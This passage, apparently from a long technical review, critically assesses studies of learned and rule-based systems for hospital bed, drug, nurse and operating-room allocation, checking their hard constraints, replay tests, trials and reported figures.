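| No messages between departments | 3,025 ± 893 | 0.227% |
| No control of admissions | 226,231 ± 23,862 | 0.368% |
| No speeding up of discharge | 3,991 ± 878 | 0.212% |
| No mask | 3,109 ± 677 | 0.190% |

Removing the mask raised the delay by 274 hours, or about 10%, which is well within the spread of either version. If the spreads are standard deviations and the runs are independent, a difference this small would need about 75 runs of each version to reach twice its standard error. The paper does not give the number of runs.

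The premature discharge rate was slightly lower without the mask, the opposite of what one would expect if the mask were preventing such discharges. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the unmasked agents restricting transfers too much, which slowed the flow through intensive care and moved congestion elsewhere. That may be right, but they report no spread for these rates, so the difference could also be noise.

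They nevertheless conclude that the mask preserves clinical safety, because the full system's rate is far below the 2.585% in the real records. The ablation doesn't support this, since the rate without the mask is just as far below. The comparison is also between simulated patients and real ones. A fairer baseline would be the same simulator under ordinary practice, for which the study gives no safety figures.

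It is also unclear what the rate measures. The paper first defines premature discharge as leaving intensive care without passing through a required step-down ward, and later as leaving before the unit's average length of stay. The second definition would normally include a large share of patients, because a few very long stays raise the average above the length of most stays.

A direct test would count forbidden transfers with and without the mask. A working mask should bring the count to zero. If the unmasked agents rarely attempted such transfers, the mask made little difference in this experiment, though it might matter in another.

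Zhang and colleagues also trained agents that took no account of their neighbours, and those results should worry a hospital more. Total delay was 2,790 hours when these agents drew their actions at random from the learned probabilities, but 463,039 hours when they always took the most probable action, about four times the delay without any adaptation. A mask would not necessarily prevent this, because each department's choice can be permitted even when the combination is disastrous. Hospitals will probably want a system that gives the same answer each time, so they should test that version rather than rely on results from one that samples.

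### What past practice passes on

If a single precedent is enough to permit a transfer, the mask permits any mistake that clinicians have made before. The MIMIC-IV records contain many premature discharges and many "ping-pong" transfers (a rate of 7.375%), in which a patient returns to a ward they had already left. A test for precedent cannot exclude either, so the mask would have to rely on the written guidelines to do so.

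The mask can also forbid good options that are rarely needed. Suppose a transfer is right for 1 in 100 patients with some condition, and the records include 50 patients with that condition. The chance that none of them needed the transfer is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and in that case the mask would forbid it. Once the system is running, new records won't contain the transfer either, so updating the mask from them would not correct the error.

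Unequal treatment can enter the mask in the same way. If clinicians seldom moved some group of patients to a better-equipped unit, a mask that distinguishes between groups may prohibit that move for them. Before using such a mask as an allocation rule, a hospital should have someone check that each prohibition has a clinical reason.

### Sending patients to overflow wards

Rules about which ward can take which patient are often easier to write down. When a specialty's ward is full, a new patient can wait or go to an *overflow ward*, which normally serves another specialty. *Inpatient Overflow Management with Proximal Policy Optimization* (Sun, Shi and Dai, 2024) cites research from several countries in which 10% to 20% of patients were in overflow wards.

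The study extends Dai and Shi's model of patients waiting in an emergency department. The earlier method searched every joint allocation, which limited it to about five wards. In a twenty-ward system, there can be more than a billion ways to assign ten waiting patients. Sun and colleagues therefore split the joint decision into single assignments:

1. Put the waiting patients in order, for example by time of arrival.
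2. For the first patient, have the network give a probability to every ward. The patient's own ward stands for continuing to wait.
3. Mask any overflow ward that is full or cannot take that specialty.
4. Draw a ward, update the number of free beds, and move on to the next patient.

Each step has at most twenty options. The allocation cannot exceed capacity, because each patient's options account for the beds that earlier patients have taken. The permitted set is never empty, because waiting is always allowed.

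Taking patients in turn can leave a later patient without a suitable bed, as in the two-bed example earlier. Training can reduce this problem here because it adjusts the network according to the cost of the whole allocation and its effect on later days. The network's input also includes the number of patients of each specialty still waiting, so it can learn to keep a scarce bed free for one of them.

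The training method, *proximal policy optimisation*, is a policy gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy in any one round. If the limit on change is 50% and an allocation starts a round with a probability of 0.20, raising that probability above 0.30 adds nothing further to the training objective.

The rules about full and unsuitable wards are hard constraints, while penalties set the order of preference among suitable wards. In the five-ward system's main setting, each waiting patient adds a penalty of 6 at every decision, and a move to the preferred overflow ward adds 30, the same as five rounds of waiting. Managers can change these numbers to give more weight to reducing waits or to keeping patients on their own wards.

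That system had 315 beds and 70 arrivals a day, based on figures from a large teaching hospital in Asia. Across six settings, the new method's average cost was 0.3% to 4.2% above that of the older method. Each round of training took about two hours instead of more than ten. Splitting up the decision therefore seems to lose little performance, although the two methods also differ in how they learn.

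For larger systems, Sun and colleagues compared the learned policy with three fixed timetables. One moves as many patients as possible at every decision, and another moves patients only at midnight. The third, which represents current practice, moves them only between 7 pm and 7 am, and it did best of the three.

| Wards | Best timetable | Learned policy | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 390 | 300 | 23% |
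| 20 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 20% |

The paper describes the reduction for twenty wards as about 25%, and *Optimal Batched Scheduling of Stochastic Processing Networks Using Atomic Action Decomposition* (2025) repeats that figure for both sizes. However, the timetable's cost is 25% higher than the learned policy's, which makes the reduction 20%.

The timetables work within the same capacity limits, so the saving comes from better choices among the permitted options. However, the comparison is with a timetable, and a real bed manager can look at who is waiting and who is about to go home. The saving also depends on the costs assigned to waiting and overflow, so it could differ at a hospital with different priorities.

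Sun and colleagues suggest that a hospital could follow the policy's most probable choice, or show staff the probabilities and let them decide which patients to move. Given what happened to the independent agents in the Boston simulation, a hospital that chose the first option should test it separately.

### Rules that the simulator takes for granted or leaves out

Sun and colleagues' simulated ten-ward hospital has a VIP department and a regular one. VIP patients may overflow into regular wards, but regular patients may never go to a VIP ward. This rule follows practice at the partner hospital. Training finds a good policy for a hospital that has the rule, but it cannot determine whether the rule is fair. A second simulation without the rule could estimate how much longer regular patients wait because of it.

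A rule missing from the simulator is harder to notice. *Markov Decision Process and Approximate Dynamic Programming for a Patient Assignment Scheduling* (2024) notes that hospital policy may restrict a patient's placement by gender or by standards of care. The overflow model counts free beds by ward and does not represent rooms. If a ward's only free beds are in rooms that women occupy, the simulator can place a man there without recording a breach.

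If the hospital masks such placements only once the system goes live, the policy will still plan to use beds that the mask forbids, so the 23% saving may shrink or disappear.

A simulated run with no breaches is weak evidence of safety, because when the simulator and the mask use the same list of rules, both omit the same things. In the Boston study, the mask and the simulated patient movements also both come from the MIMIC-IV records. A transfer that never appears in those records probably never occurs in the simulator, so the experiment could not show whether barring it helps.

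Simulators are more useful for comparing designs under the same assumptions, for example to see whether a rule of thumb raises costs or how many isolation rooms to keep free. Designers can also use them to discover, before any patient is affected, that a set of agents can bring a hospital to a standstill. To look for missing rules, a hospital could show bed managers a sample of simulated placements and ask which they would refuse.

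## Tests on past hospital records

Many researchers test a system on the records of past patients because these contain unusual cases that a simulator's designers may have missed. They compare the system's choices with those of the staff, without affecting live patients. In a *replay*, they also simulate moving the patients as the system recommends, while arrivals and discharges follow the records.

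### Removing drug interactions from a recommendation

Most studies compare systems that differ both in the model and in how they apply the rules, so it is hard to tell which made the difference. Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *From Scores to Safe Sets*, kept the model fixed and changed only the last step. The task is to recommend a list of drugs for a hospital patient while limiting the number of pairs that interact. This is similar to allocating beds because whether one drug is acceptable depends on which others are on the list, although drugs are not scarce in the way beds are.

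The study uses about 14,000 visits from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical care records. An existing model, which the researchers did not retrain, scores 151 drugs for each patient. A published list flags 1,425 pairs of these drugs as interacting. Every method gets the same scores and the same limit on flagged pairs. For any given patient, all methods must return the same number of drugs (26.78 on average), so none can look safer by recommending fewer.

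Three of the methods start with the highest-scoring drugs and repair the list:

- *Greedy repair* finds a flagged pair and removes the drug with the lower score. It repeats this until the list is within the limit, then refills it with the highest-scoring drugs that fit.
- *Degree-aware repair* removes the drug that is in the most flagged pairs, and refills the list in the same way.
- The third method takes the degree-aware list and swaps single drugs for as long as a swap raises the total score within the limit.

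The fourth method is an integer programme that chooses the whole list at once. A small example shows why repair can go wrong. Suppose a patient needs three drugs, none of which may interact with each other. Drug A scores 0.90 and interacts with B and C. Drugs D and E score 0.20 and 0.10 and interact with nothing. The table gives the total score of each method's list under two sets of scores for B and C.

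| Scores of B and C | Greedy | Degree-aware | With swaps | Joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 0.30 and 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

In the first row, greedy repair keeps A because it is worth more than B or C alone, although B and C together are worth more than A. In the second row, degree-aware repair removes A because it is in two flagged pairs, although it is worth more than B and C combined. Swapping can't bring A back because that would mean removing both B and C, and the method swaps only one drug at a time.

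### How much the joint choice gained

The study uses *Jaccard similarity* to measure agreement with what clinicians prescribed. This is the number of drugs on both lists divided by the number on either. If the system recommends 27 drugs, the clinicians prescribed 25, and 15 are on both lists, the similarity is 15/37, or about 0.41. The limits are shares of all the pairs on the list.

| Method | Loose limit (13.6%) | Moderate (10%) | Strict (8%) |
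|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy repair | 0.4107 | 0.3920 | 0.3790 |
| Degree-aware repair | 0.4155 | 0.4035 | 0.3937 |
| Degree-aware with swaps | 0.4186 | 0.4062 | 0.3963 |
| Joint choice | 0.4207 | 0.4112 | 0.4027 |

The joint choice performed best at every limit, and its lead over the best repair method grew from 0.0021 to 0.0064 as the limit tightened. The lead is unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers fixed every design choice before they scored the test visits, and the 95% interval at the strict limit is 0.0049 to 0.0078. The joint choice also stayed ahead when they rescaled the model's scores in two other ways.

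The joint choice's lead over the best repair method is small, though. At the strict limit, it matched an average of about 14.66 prescribed drugs per patient and that method about 14.48, a difference of roughly one drug for every six patients. It matched two more drugs for every three patients than greedy repair, which programmers might well use when short of time.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that the joint choice removed more drugs that clinicians had not prescribed, about 2.05 per patient compared with 1.46 for the best repair method. But the list has a fixed length, so every removed drug needs a replacement, and about 2.6 of the joint choice's 3.4 replacements were also drugs that clinicians had not prescribed. All four methods produced lists with more such drugs than the model's original list. The fixed length makes the comparison fair, but a hospital would not add a drug to a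 patient's chart to keep the total at 27.

### A budget of interactions

The limit in this experiment is hard in that no list can exceed it, but it caps the total number of flagged interactions and doesn't ban any particular combination. A list of 27 drugs contains 351 pairs, so the strict limit still allows 28 flagged interactions, and the loose one allows 48. Flagged pairs make up 12.6% of all possible pairs among the 151 drugs, so a list drawn at random would meet the loose limit on average. Even the tightest limit in a further test, 2%, allowed seven interactions.

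Every flagged pair also counts the same, so the programme may keep a dangerous combination and drop a trivial one if that gives a higher score. The list of interactions does not account for severity or dose, and the constraint ignores allergies and kidney function, so Agarwal and colleagues do not claim that the resulting drug lists are clinically safe. A hospital could ban a dangerous pair outright by adding the constraint xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1, which prevents the programme from choosing both drugs, and apply the budget only to milder interactions.

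Tightening the limit from 13.6% to 8% lowered the joint choice's similarity from 0.4207 to 0.4027. That drop is nearly three times the joint choice's lead over the best repair method, so tightening the limit affected similarity more than the choice between the two methods did.

The drop in similarity does not show harm to patients. The clinicians were not working to this limit, and the study reports no interaction rate for their prescriptions. If a clinician prescribed two drugs that interact badly and the system leaves one out, its similarity falls although the patient may be better off. A system that copied every prescription would score 1 without improving any of them. The experiment gives good evidence that joint choice preserves more of a model's preferences under a given limit, but prescriptions alone cannot show whether those preferences are good for patients.

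### Forecasting emergencies in a German hospital

Bed assignment has no equivalent of the prescription list, because a good placement depends on who else is in the hospital that day. Researchers usually replay the records and score the outcome themselves.

In *Combining machine learning and optimization for the operational patient-bed assignment problem*, Schäfer, Walther and colleagues (2023) tested a bed-assignment system on 2016 records from five wards of 24 beds in a large German hospital. Up to 90% of the patients were emergencies, so the system has to decide how many beds to hold for people who have not arrived yet. It forecasts emergency admissions from the weekday, holidays, the weather, local fairs and the previous day's admissions. The typical forecast error was 17% lower than with historical averages in one department and 10.5% lower in the other.

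The learned part predicts arrivals, and a search procedure then assigns beds under a written objective. Three constraints are hard: each patient can have only one bed, no two patients can share a bed, and men and women may not share a room. The system considers only beds that meet the patient's equipment needs and any isolation requirement of people already in the room. A patient who gets no bed waits in an overflow area such as a hallway or treatment room, so there is always a fallback.

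Other considerations affect only the score. The system loses points when roommates differ in age or when a ward needs more nursing than it has staff for, and it gains points when everyone in a room belongs to the same department. The weights are based on those the hospital uses. A day in a bed adds about 10 points for a patient with a planned admission, 9 for an emergency patient and 4 for an emergency patient who is only forecast. Each unit of nursing care beyond a ward's capacity subtracts 2 points a day. If no better bed is free, the system will therefore overload a ward by four units to place one emergency patient. A hospital that regards its staffing limit as a safety rule would have to make it a hard constraint.

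The researchers compared the new system with their earlier one, which used average arrivals and a simpler search. They replayed nine 21-day periods, each with about 1,500 events such as arrivals, discharges and changes in the expected length of stay. The new system earned 0.6% to 3.3% more points, depending on the period. The paper's text gives the average gain as 1.4% and its table gives 2.3%, but the nine results in the table average 2.0%. Better forecasts alone account for about 1.5 percentage points of that 2.0%, and the better search accounts for the rest.

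These gains are modest, and they are measured in the same total that the system tries to maximise. The study does not compare the system's placements with those of the hospital's bed managers, so it can't show that the system would do better. The experiment replayed past records and did not assign beds to patients, although Schäfer and colleagues write of deploying their method in real-life scenarios.

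They also gave a commercial solver five minutes to solve each problem as an integer programme. With 24 to 72 beds, it found better plans than their own method, though it could never prove that a plan was the best possible. With 96 or 120 beds, it found no feasible plan. A hospital that relies on an integer programme therefore needs a quick method in reserve, in case the solver has found no plan when it is stopped. The earlier system's simple search could serve, since it respects the same hard constraints and took less than a second on average with 120 beds.

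### Beds across a whole hospital

A coarser plan can cover a much larger hospital. *Hospital-Wide Inpatient Flow Optimization* (Bertsimas and Pauphilet, 2023) assigns each waiting patient to a ward rather than to a bed, and for the rest of the day plans only how many patients move between wards. Its programme usually took about a second for a hospital of nearly 600 beds, and almost always less than a minute.

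Learned models forecast discharges, intensive care needs and new bed requests. Because the forecasts can be wrong, the programme plans for the worst case within a range around each one. It reruns every two hours with updated figures, and only the placements for the next two hours take effect.

A ward's capacity is a hard constraint, and each patient has a list of wards that are out of bounds. The model also allows each patient only one move a day. The paper explains how to add same-sex rooms, by dividing each ward's beds into those for men, those for women and those for either. The match between patient and ward, however, is partly a matter of price:

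| Placement | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ward's main specialty, right level of care | 0 |
| Ward's secondary specialty | 1 |
| Patient who needs general care, in intensive care | 3 |
| Patient who needs intensive care, on a general ward | 6 |

In this part of the objective, leaving one patient without intensive care carries the same penalty as putting six patients on wards where their specialty is secondary. Bertsimas and Pauphilet say that setting such penalties precisely is an open problem, and they chose theirs in discussion with the hospital. Putting a patient on a ward that does not serve their specialty at all carries an infinite penalty, which amounts to a ban.

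The researchers replayed 236 days from January to August 2019 and compared the results with what the hospital did. An *off-service placement* puts a patient on a ward for another specialty, like the overflow wards in the simulations described earlier.

| Average change | One-day runs | Seven-day runs |
|---|---|---|
| Off-service placements | −6% | −24% |
| Waiting time, unplanned patients | −20% | −35% |
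| Waiting time, planned patients | −11% | −18% |

The 24% in the paper's abstract comes from the longer runs. Each run starts from the hospital's actual state, including its backlog of patients, and a longer run gives the system time to clear it. But a longer run also drifts further from what happened. The replay keeps every discharge at its recorded time, although a patient on a better-suited ward might go home sooner. Bertsimas and Pauphilet argue that this makes their estimate cautious, which seems reasonable if the new placements are better.

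Other features of the replay favour the system. After surgery, patients cannot leave the recovery unit until the anaesthetic wears off. The hospital's recorded waits include that time, but the system can assign a bed as soon as the patient enters the unit, and the replay treats the move as done within two hours. Some of the 18% is therefore probably an artefact, as the authors warn. The system also admitted about 12% more unplanned patients than the hospital had. These extra patients had asked for a bed but left the queue without one, and the reasons weren't recorded. Some may have been badly served, while others may have recovered or gone elsewhere and never needed the bed.

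Staff would also ignore some recommendations. In one-day runs where the system's choice took effect for only a random 20% of patients, the hospital still got about 70% of the reduction in off-service placements, but waiting times fell by only about 7%. Real staff would not choose at random which advice to follow, and the benefit could be smaller if they rejected mainly the unusual placements.

In the one-day runs, about 38% of unplanned patients had a better result than in reality and 20% had a worse one. All of these placements met the hard constraints.

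### Who chooses first

A patient's bed can also affect their health directly. Spores of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, can survive on surfaces, so the risk of infection depends partly on who used the room before. *Sequential Decision Making with Limited Resources* describes a system that learns from records how good each bed would be for each patient. It then assigns each patient, in order of risk, the best bed still free. The researchers tested it on simulated data and on records from a large urban hospital.

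*Evaluating Learned and Rule-Based Policies for Hospital Bed Assignment* (Wong, 2022), an MIT thesis, studies the same two steps in a simulation. Policies that prioritized the highest-risk patients did better than purely greedy ones. In both designs, the hard limit is that a bed must be free, while infection risk affects the score but doesn't rule out any placement. Neither result comes from a deployment.

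The finding suggests that a simple fixed rule about who goes first can improve the results of using a learned score. It also gives a clinical reason for the order, which was a matter of luck in the earlier example with beds X and Y, but taking turns still has the same drawback.

Another weakness of the first of these designs is that the system learns its scores as though every bed were always available. A score may then include the benefit of a good bed next week that turns out to be occupied.

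### Outcomes that nobody recorded

To find out whether a new policy would reduce infections, researchers need to know what would have happened in beds that patients did not get. Wong examines one way to estimate this, called *weighted importance sampling*. It reuses the recorded outcomes but gives more weight to cases where the staff did what the new policy would have done. If Gᵢ is the outcome of case i, the estimate is

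Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

For a single decision, the weight wᵢ is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded option, divided by the probability that the staff would. Suppose the staff gave 10% of a group of patients a single room, and the new policy would give one to everyone in the group. Patients who got a single room then have a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The rest have a weight of 0, so the estimate depends only on the 10% who got one.

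For a series of decisions, the weights multiply, and soon few records are usable. If the new policy picks an option that staff chose only 10% of the time at each of five decisions in a row, only 0.1⁵ of the cases, or 1 in 100,000, match it throughout. A data set of 14,000 visits would probably contain none. If the staff never chose an option, weighting the records cannot show how it would have turned out.

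The method also assumes that the records contain whatever guided the staff's decisions. If nurses gave single rooms to patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded the frailty, the outcomes will make single rooms look worse than they are.

Allocation rules make this problem somewhat easier. If the staff mostly followed the same rules, the options they never tried are often ones the system is also forbidden to choose. The rules do not help with options that are permitted but rare, and a learned recommender is most likely to add value by finding good uses for those.

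Some researchers avoid the problem by generating the outcomes. Zaccagnino and colleagues tested PROMETHEUS, the system described earlier that selects patients for more intensive care, on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, where they knew what would have happened to each patient with and without a service. They could therefore check the system's estimates directly. However, a good result shows only that the method works when real patients respond roughly as the generated ones do.

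Hospital records can also leave out patients' needs. Bertsimas and Pauphilet wanted to predict who would need intensive care, but their data showed only who moved into or out of an intensive care unit. A patient who needed a bed there and never got one looks the same in the data as a patient who did not need one. A model trained on these records partly learns how many beds the hospital had, and may predict low demand for the patients who went without. The researchers left ward occupancy out of the model's inputs and allowed for error around its predictions. These steps probably reduce the problem, but they can't recover unrecorded requests.

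### When the records break the rules

Staff do not always follow written rules. According to Bertsimas and Pauphilet, wards fairly often hold more patients than they have licensed beds, especially around midday, when new patients arrive before others have left. The extra patients lie on stretchers or in corridors.

A replay needs a way to handle records in which the hospital exceeded its own limits. Suppose a ward has 30 licensed beds and the records show 32 patients at noon. If the limit of 30 is a hard constraint on the whole ward, the replay has no valid starting point. Researchers could raise the limit to 32, but that makes the breach part of the rules. They could allow extra beds with a penalty, which Bertsimas and Pauphilet offer as an extension of their model, but that makes the limit a soft constraint. They could also apply the rule only to new placements, so that the 32 patients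 stay where they are and nobody else may enter until fewer than 30 remain. This keeps the rule hard for everything the system does, and would work in a live hospital too.

The choice affects the comparison with staff. If staff could use corridors and the system could not, the replay will understate how well the system would do under equal conditions. If the system got the extra beds as ordinary capacity, any short waits in the replay may depend on patients lying in corridors.

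Breaches also distort any measure of agreement with the records. If 5% of recorded placements broke a rule, a system that always follows the rule can agree with at most 95% of them. A model without rules could score higher by learning to repeat the breaches, so a hospital that chose the system with the highest agreement might choose that model.

Some apparent breaches are only errors in the recorded times. Staff may enter a move after it has happened, or enter it early to hold a bed. If a woman leaves a room at one o'clock, a man takes her place at two, and nobody records her departure until three, the data show a mixed room for an hour.

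Before a replay, a hospital should therefore check the old records against its written rules and count how often each rule was broken. Bed managers can then review a sample of the breaches and identify which were clerical errors, which were mistakes and which were deliberate. If they think most of the deliberate breaches of a rule were justified, the rule probably lacks an exception, and a system that enforced it as written would refuse placements that staff had good reason to make.

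## Trials with people and hospital deployments

Controlled trials can show how people choose when a system limits their options, unlike records of past decisions, which come from staff who worked without the system. The trials below recruited people online rather than in hospitals, so they test the principle of limiting options but not its use by hospital staff.

### Choosing from a list that a model has shortened

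In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) asked 1,600 people to fight wildfires in a computer game. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire spreads at random from burning tiles to healthy neighbours. A tile burns for three steps unless the player puts it out. Each person played ten games, and the score for each game was the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

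A model trained by reinforcement learning scored every burning tile. The system then faded out the tiles with low scores, and players could choose only from the rest. It built each list in three steps:

1. Rescale the scores so that the best tile has 1 and the worst has 0.
2. Add the same small random amount to every score except the best.
3. Keep the best tile and every tile whose score is now within ε of it.

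The number ε controls how much choice the player has. At 0, the list usually contains only the model's top-ranked tile, and at 1 it contains every burning tile. These extremes amount to the model choosing alone and the player choosing alone, so the best value of ε does at least as well on average as either.

At the best setting, around 0.1, players using the system earned 29.65% more reward than players with a free choice and 2.31% more than the model alone. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so these figures presumably mean that 29.65% and 2.31% fewer tiles burned. On that reading, if players with a free choice lost 50 tiles, players using the system would lose about 35.2 and the model alone about 36.0. The model alone would therefore achieve about 94% of the improvement, and the player's choice would save less than one more tile per game.

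Even that small gain may be an overestimate. The researchers chose the best setting from the same games in which they measured it, so the optimiser's curse applies to their result (p = 0.01) as well. However, several other settings also beat both the model and the unaided players, and simulations before the trial had pointed to values of ε below 0.3. A new trial at one fixed setting would give a fairer estimate.

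### Why a shortened list is not a permitted set

These lists come from the model's scores, not from written rules. For the five beds from the first section, the rescaled scores are A 1.00, B 0.92, C 0.60, D 0.46 and E 0. With ε at 0.10, and leaving out the random amount, the system would offer staff beds A and B, which the rules forbid, and omit the two permitted beds.

Unlike an allocation rule, the system can also give different results for the same situation, because it uses a random amount. Straitouri and colleagues add this randomness so that average results change gradually with ε, so a test at 0.10 also gives information about 0.11. A hospital could probably remove the randomness once it had chosen a value for ε.

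The two kinds of restriction can work together if the rules are applied first and the model then shortens the list of remaining options. In that order, the safety argument holds whether a model or a tired bed manager makes the final choice.

The trial is a poor guide to how written rules would affect decision quality, because the system in the game hid options that a good model rated poorly. A written rule hides options for other reasons, and some of the hidden options may be the best available. Rules that leave twenty of thirty beds to choose from also do little to make the choice easier. Straitouri and colleagues call their game a toy task and say that high-stakes uses would need further work on safety and fairness.

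### Whether people may choose outside the list

Hospitals usually let staff override a system, so it matters whether people do better when they can choose an answer the system didn't list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people who identified what was in distorted photographs, with 16 possible answers such as chair, bottle or boat. In the strict version, people had to pick from the system's list, while in the lenient version they could also choose "Other" and give any answer.

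The system built its lists by *conformal prediction*, which uses a model's past errors to decide how long a list should be. Suppose we have 99 test images with known answers and want the list to contain the right answer about 90% of the time. For each image, we subtract the probability the model gave the right answer from 1, then sort the 99 results from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 0.70, the list for a new image includes every answer the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. Lists tend to be longer for images that are harder to classify.

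At every competitive list length, people gave more correct answers with the strict version, which made them choose from the list, than with the lenient one, which let them answer outside it. This held even though a strict list guarantees a mistake whenever it omits the right answer. Suppose the list contains the right answer for 95 of 100 images. If people using the lenient version get 2 of the other 5 right but lose 4 correct answers by leaving the list on the 95, they end up with 2 fewer correct answers than under the strict version.

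*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar explanation for the result. In the lenient version, people chose the right answer when it was missing from the list less often than they chose a wrong answer when the right one was on the list. But some of those wrong answers were also on the list, so people could have made the same mistakes in the strict version. The direct comparison of accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than the explanation.

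The result also depends on whether the person or the model has more information. The model alone was right 84.8% of the time and people alone 76.0%, so restricting people to the model's suggestions was likely to help. A bed manager may have information that the model lacks, such as that a patient is frightened of being alone or that a monitor broke this morning. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for trials with experts such as doctors, and note that these would cost far more than the £7,150 they spent.

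Even if requiring people to choose from a list raises average accuracy, it can harm someone whom a free choice would have helped. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies this problem. A hospital accepts the same risk when it imposes a hard rule, but it does so to prevent a specific harm, whereas a conformal list omits right answers because the model gave them low probabilities.

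The photograph trial also let people choose any answer when the list was empty, which made sense because an empty list omits the right answer. A hospital that copied the software to assign beds would need to change this, because staff could otherwise pick a forbidden bed, which would be dangerous.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, studies a task closer to hospital allocation. In it, 800 people recruited online assigned patients to appointment slots in a fictional hospital, completing 6,400 tasks under time limits. The researchers used these data in a system called CoMatch, which assigns some of the patients itself and leaves the rest to a person. A hospital could combine this with a shortened list, which divides the work by option rather than by patient. The capacity rules would then have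 to cover the combined result, because the system and the person could each stay within capacity and still use the same slot.

### Sharing nurses among hospitals in Indiana

Indiana University Health runs 16 hospitals, and one may be short of nurses on a day when another has too many. In *Delta Coverage*, Helm, Shi and colleagues describe a system that recommends when nurses should travel between the hospitals. Each Monday, it plans which nurses to put on call for a week about two weeks ahead. At 4 a.m. each day, it updates its forecasts and recommends who should travel the next day. A manager then deploys the nurses.

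The programme has several rules:

- Nurses travel only within a small group of hospitals, called a pod.
- The system can put on call only nurses who are available at their home hospital, and can send only nurses who are on call.
- A nurse who travels to a distant hospital stays for several days, which avoids two long drives around a 12-hour shift.
- Nurses work at their home hospital between one trip and the next.
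- There are limits on how often a nurse is on call without being needed, how much remote work the programme uses, and how unevenly it serves the hospitals.

Helm and colleagues enforced the last two items with a mix of constraints and adjustable settings. They do not list all the constraints, so it is unclear which of these are hard.

The system treats the number of nurses a hospital needs as a soft target. It counts one nurse for every two patients in intensive care or every four on a medical or surgical ward, and adds a penalty for each missing nurse. A hard constraint would often rule out every plan, because a few travelling nurses cannot fill every gap.

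The learned model forecasts how many patients each hospital will have over the next 21 days. Only an optimiser proposes transfers, and its written constraints keep nurses within their pod even when a forecast is wrong. A bad forecast can still send a nurse to the wrong hospital in the pod.

The model produces many possible futures instead of one number. Suppose a hospital has 20 nurses on the schedule and is equally likely to need 16 or 24. Half the time it will be four nurses short, but a forecast of the average need, 20, would not show this. The system can put a nurse on call for the possible shortage and cancel the trip if the patients do not come.

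The model also predicts the total change from today's patient numbers, because errors can accumulate when each day's forecast is based on the previous day's. It represents links between hospitals because an outbreak can fill several at once and leave none with spare nurses.

Before the pilot, the team tested the recommendations on two months of past data, then ran the system live for about five months to log what it would have achieved. They estimated that understaffing would fall by 4% in the first test and 5% in the second. A severe nursing shortage then delayed the pilot until May 2023. When the team restarted the system, they found that the hospitals had reclassified the acuity of some units and that one large hospital was missing from the central data. The billing records had also counted some patients twice, once in surgery and once in the bed held for them. Staffing rules could not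 have corrected these errors because they would have used the same counts.

### What the pilot's figures compare

Ten nurses and six hospitals took part in the pilot. Helm and colleagues, who developed the system, report 13% less understaffing and 5% less overstaffing. They had no control group and instead calculated, for each shift a travelling nurse worked, what staffing would have been if the nurse had worked at a fixed home hospital.

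This comparison estimates the benefit of moving nurses compared with leaving them at their home hospitals. It does not measure how much the learned forecast contributed, because a manager could also have moved nurses using a list of that day's shortages. To isolate the forecast's contribution, the researchers could have run the same optimiser with a simple average of past patient numbers. The result also depends on which home hospital they assigned to each nurse. If that hospital was well staffed, almost any move would look useful.

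Moving a nurse changes neither the total number of nurses nor the total number needed, so it should reduce the shortage and the surplus by the same amount. Helm and colleagues report 24.5 fewer understaffed shifts in the pilot but 28.5 fewer overstaffed ones. They do not explain the difference, though the two measures may cover slightly different shifts or units.

The annual estimates multiply the pilot's results by about ten. The reduction of 24.5 understaffed shifts in 36 days scales to about 248 a year (24.5 × 365/36). But the analysis covers 7 May to 23 June, which is 48 calendar days. If the 36 days are only those on which travelling nurses worked, the annual figure should be about 186 (24.5 × 365/48). Both figures assume that the rest of the year resembles May and June, although winter infections can fill several hospitals at once. The estimated saving of $400,000 a year has the same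 weakness.

A larger extrapolation is even less reliable. The pilot avoided one understaffed shift for every four that a travelling nurse worked, so Helm and colleagues count each travelling nurse as 1.25 ordinary ones. They then apply this ratio to all 1.7 million hospital nurses in the United States, and the gain would nearly cover a shortage of half a million. But the first few nurses to travel fill the easiest gaps, and as more travel, fewer surplus nurses remain to be moved. If every hospital is short, moving nurses cannot reduce the total shortage.

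Rural hospitals had feared that city hospitals would take most of the nurses. In the pilot, the two most rural hospitals benefited notably, and Helm and colleagues describe the division among hospitals as very fair. They report a Gini coefficient of 0.29, where 0 means that every hospital has an equal share. That figure covers only five of the six hospitals over a few weeks. Leaving out the sixth is reasonable, since it was well staffed and presumably needed little help.

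The pilot is good evidence that a hospital group can run such a system and that nurses will travel under its rules. The size of the benefit is much less certain, and the pilot does not show how much of it came from the learned model and how much from having nurses who can move.

### An operating-room system with no learned model

*Development and clinical application of an Intelligent Operating Room Scheduling System* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a hospital in Ningxia, China, that assigns operating rooms and nurses using written rules instead of machine learning. A weekly table links rooms to surgeons, teams and departments. The system looks first for a room linked to the surgeon, then to the team leader, and then to the department. It also applies daily capacity limits and sends special cases, such as robotic surgery, to suitable rooms.

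Nurses belong to 12 specialty groups or a general pool. The system assigns a nurse from the group that matches the operation, and uses another group only if nobody suitable is available. Staff start each assignment with one click and can change the result by hand.

| | January–June 2025, manual | July–December 2025, with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling time per day | 7.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
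| Operations with a nurse from the matching specialty | 78.6% | 94.3% |
| Nurses satisfied with the fairness of performance pay | 61.5% | 88.3% |

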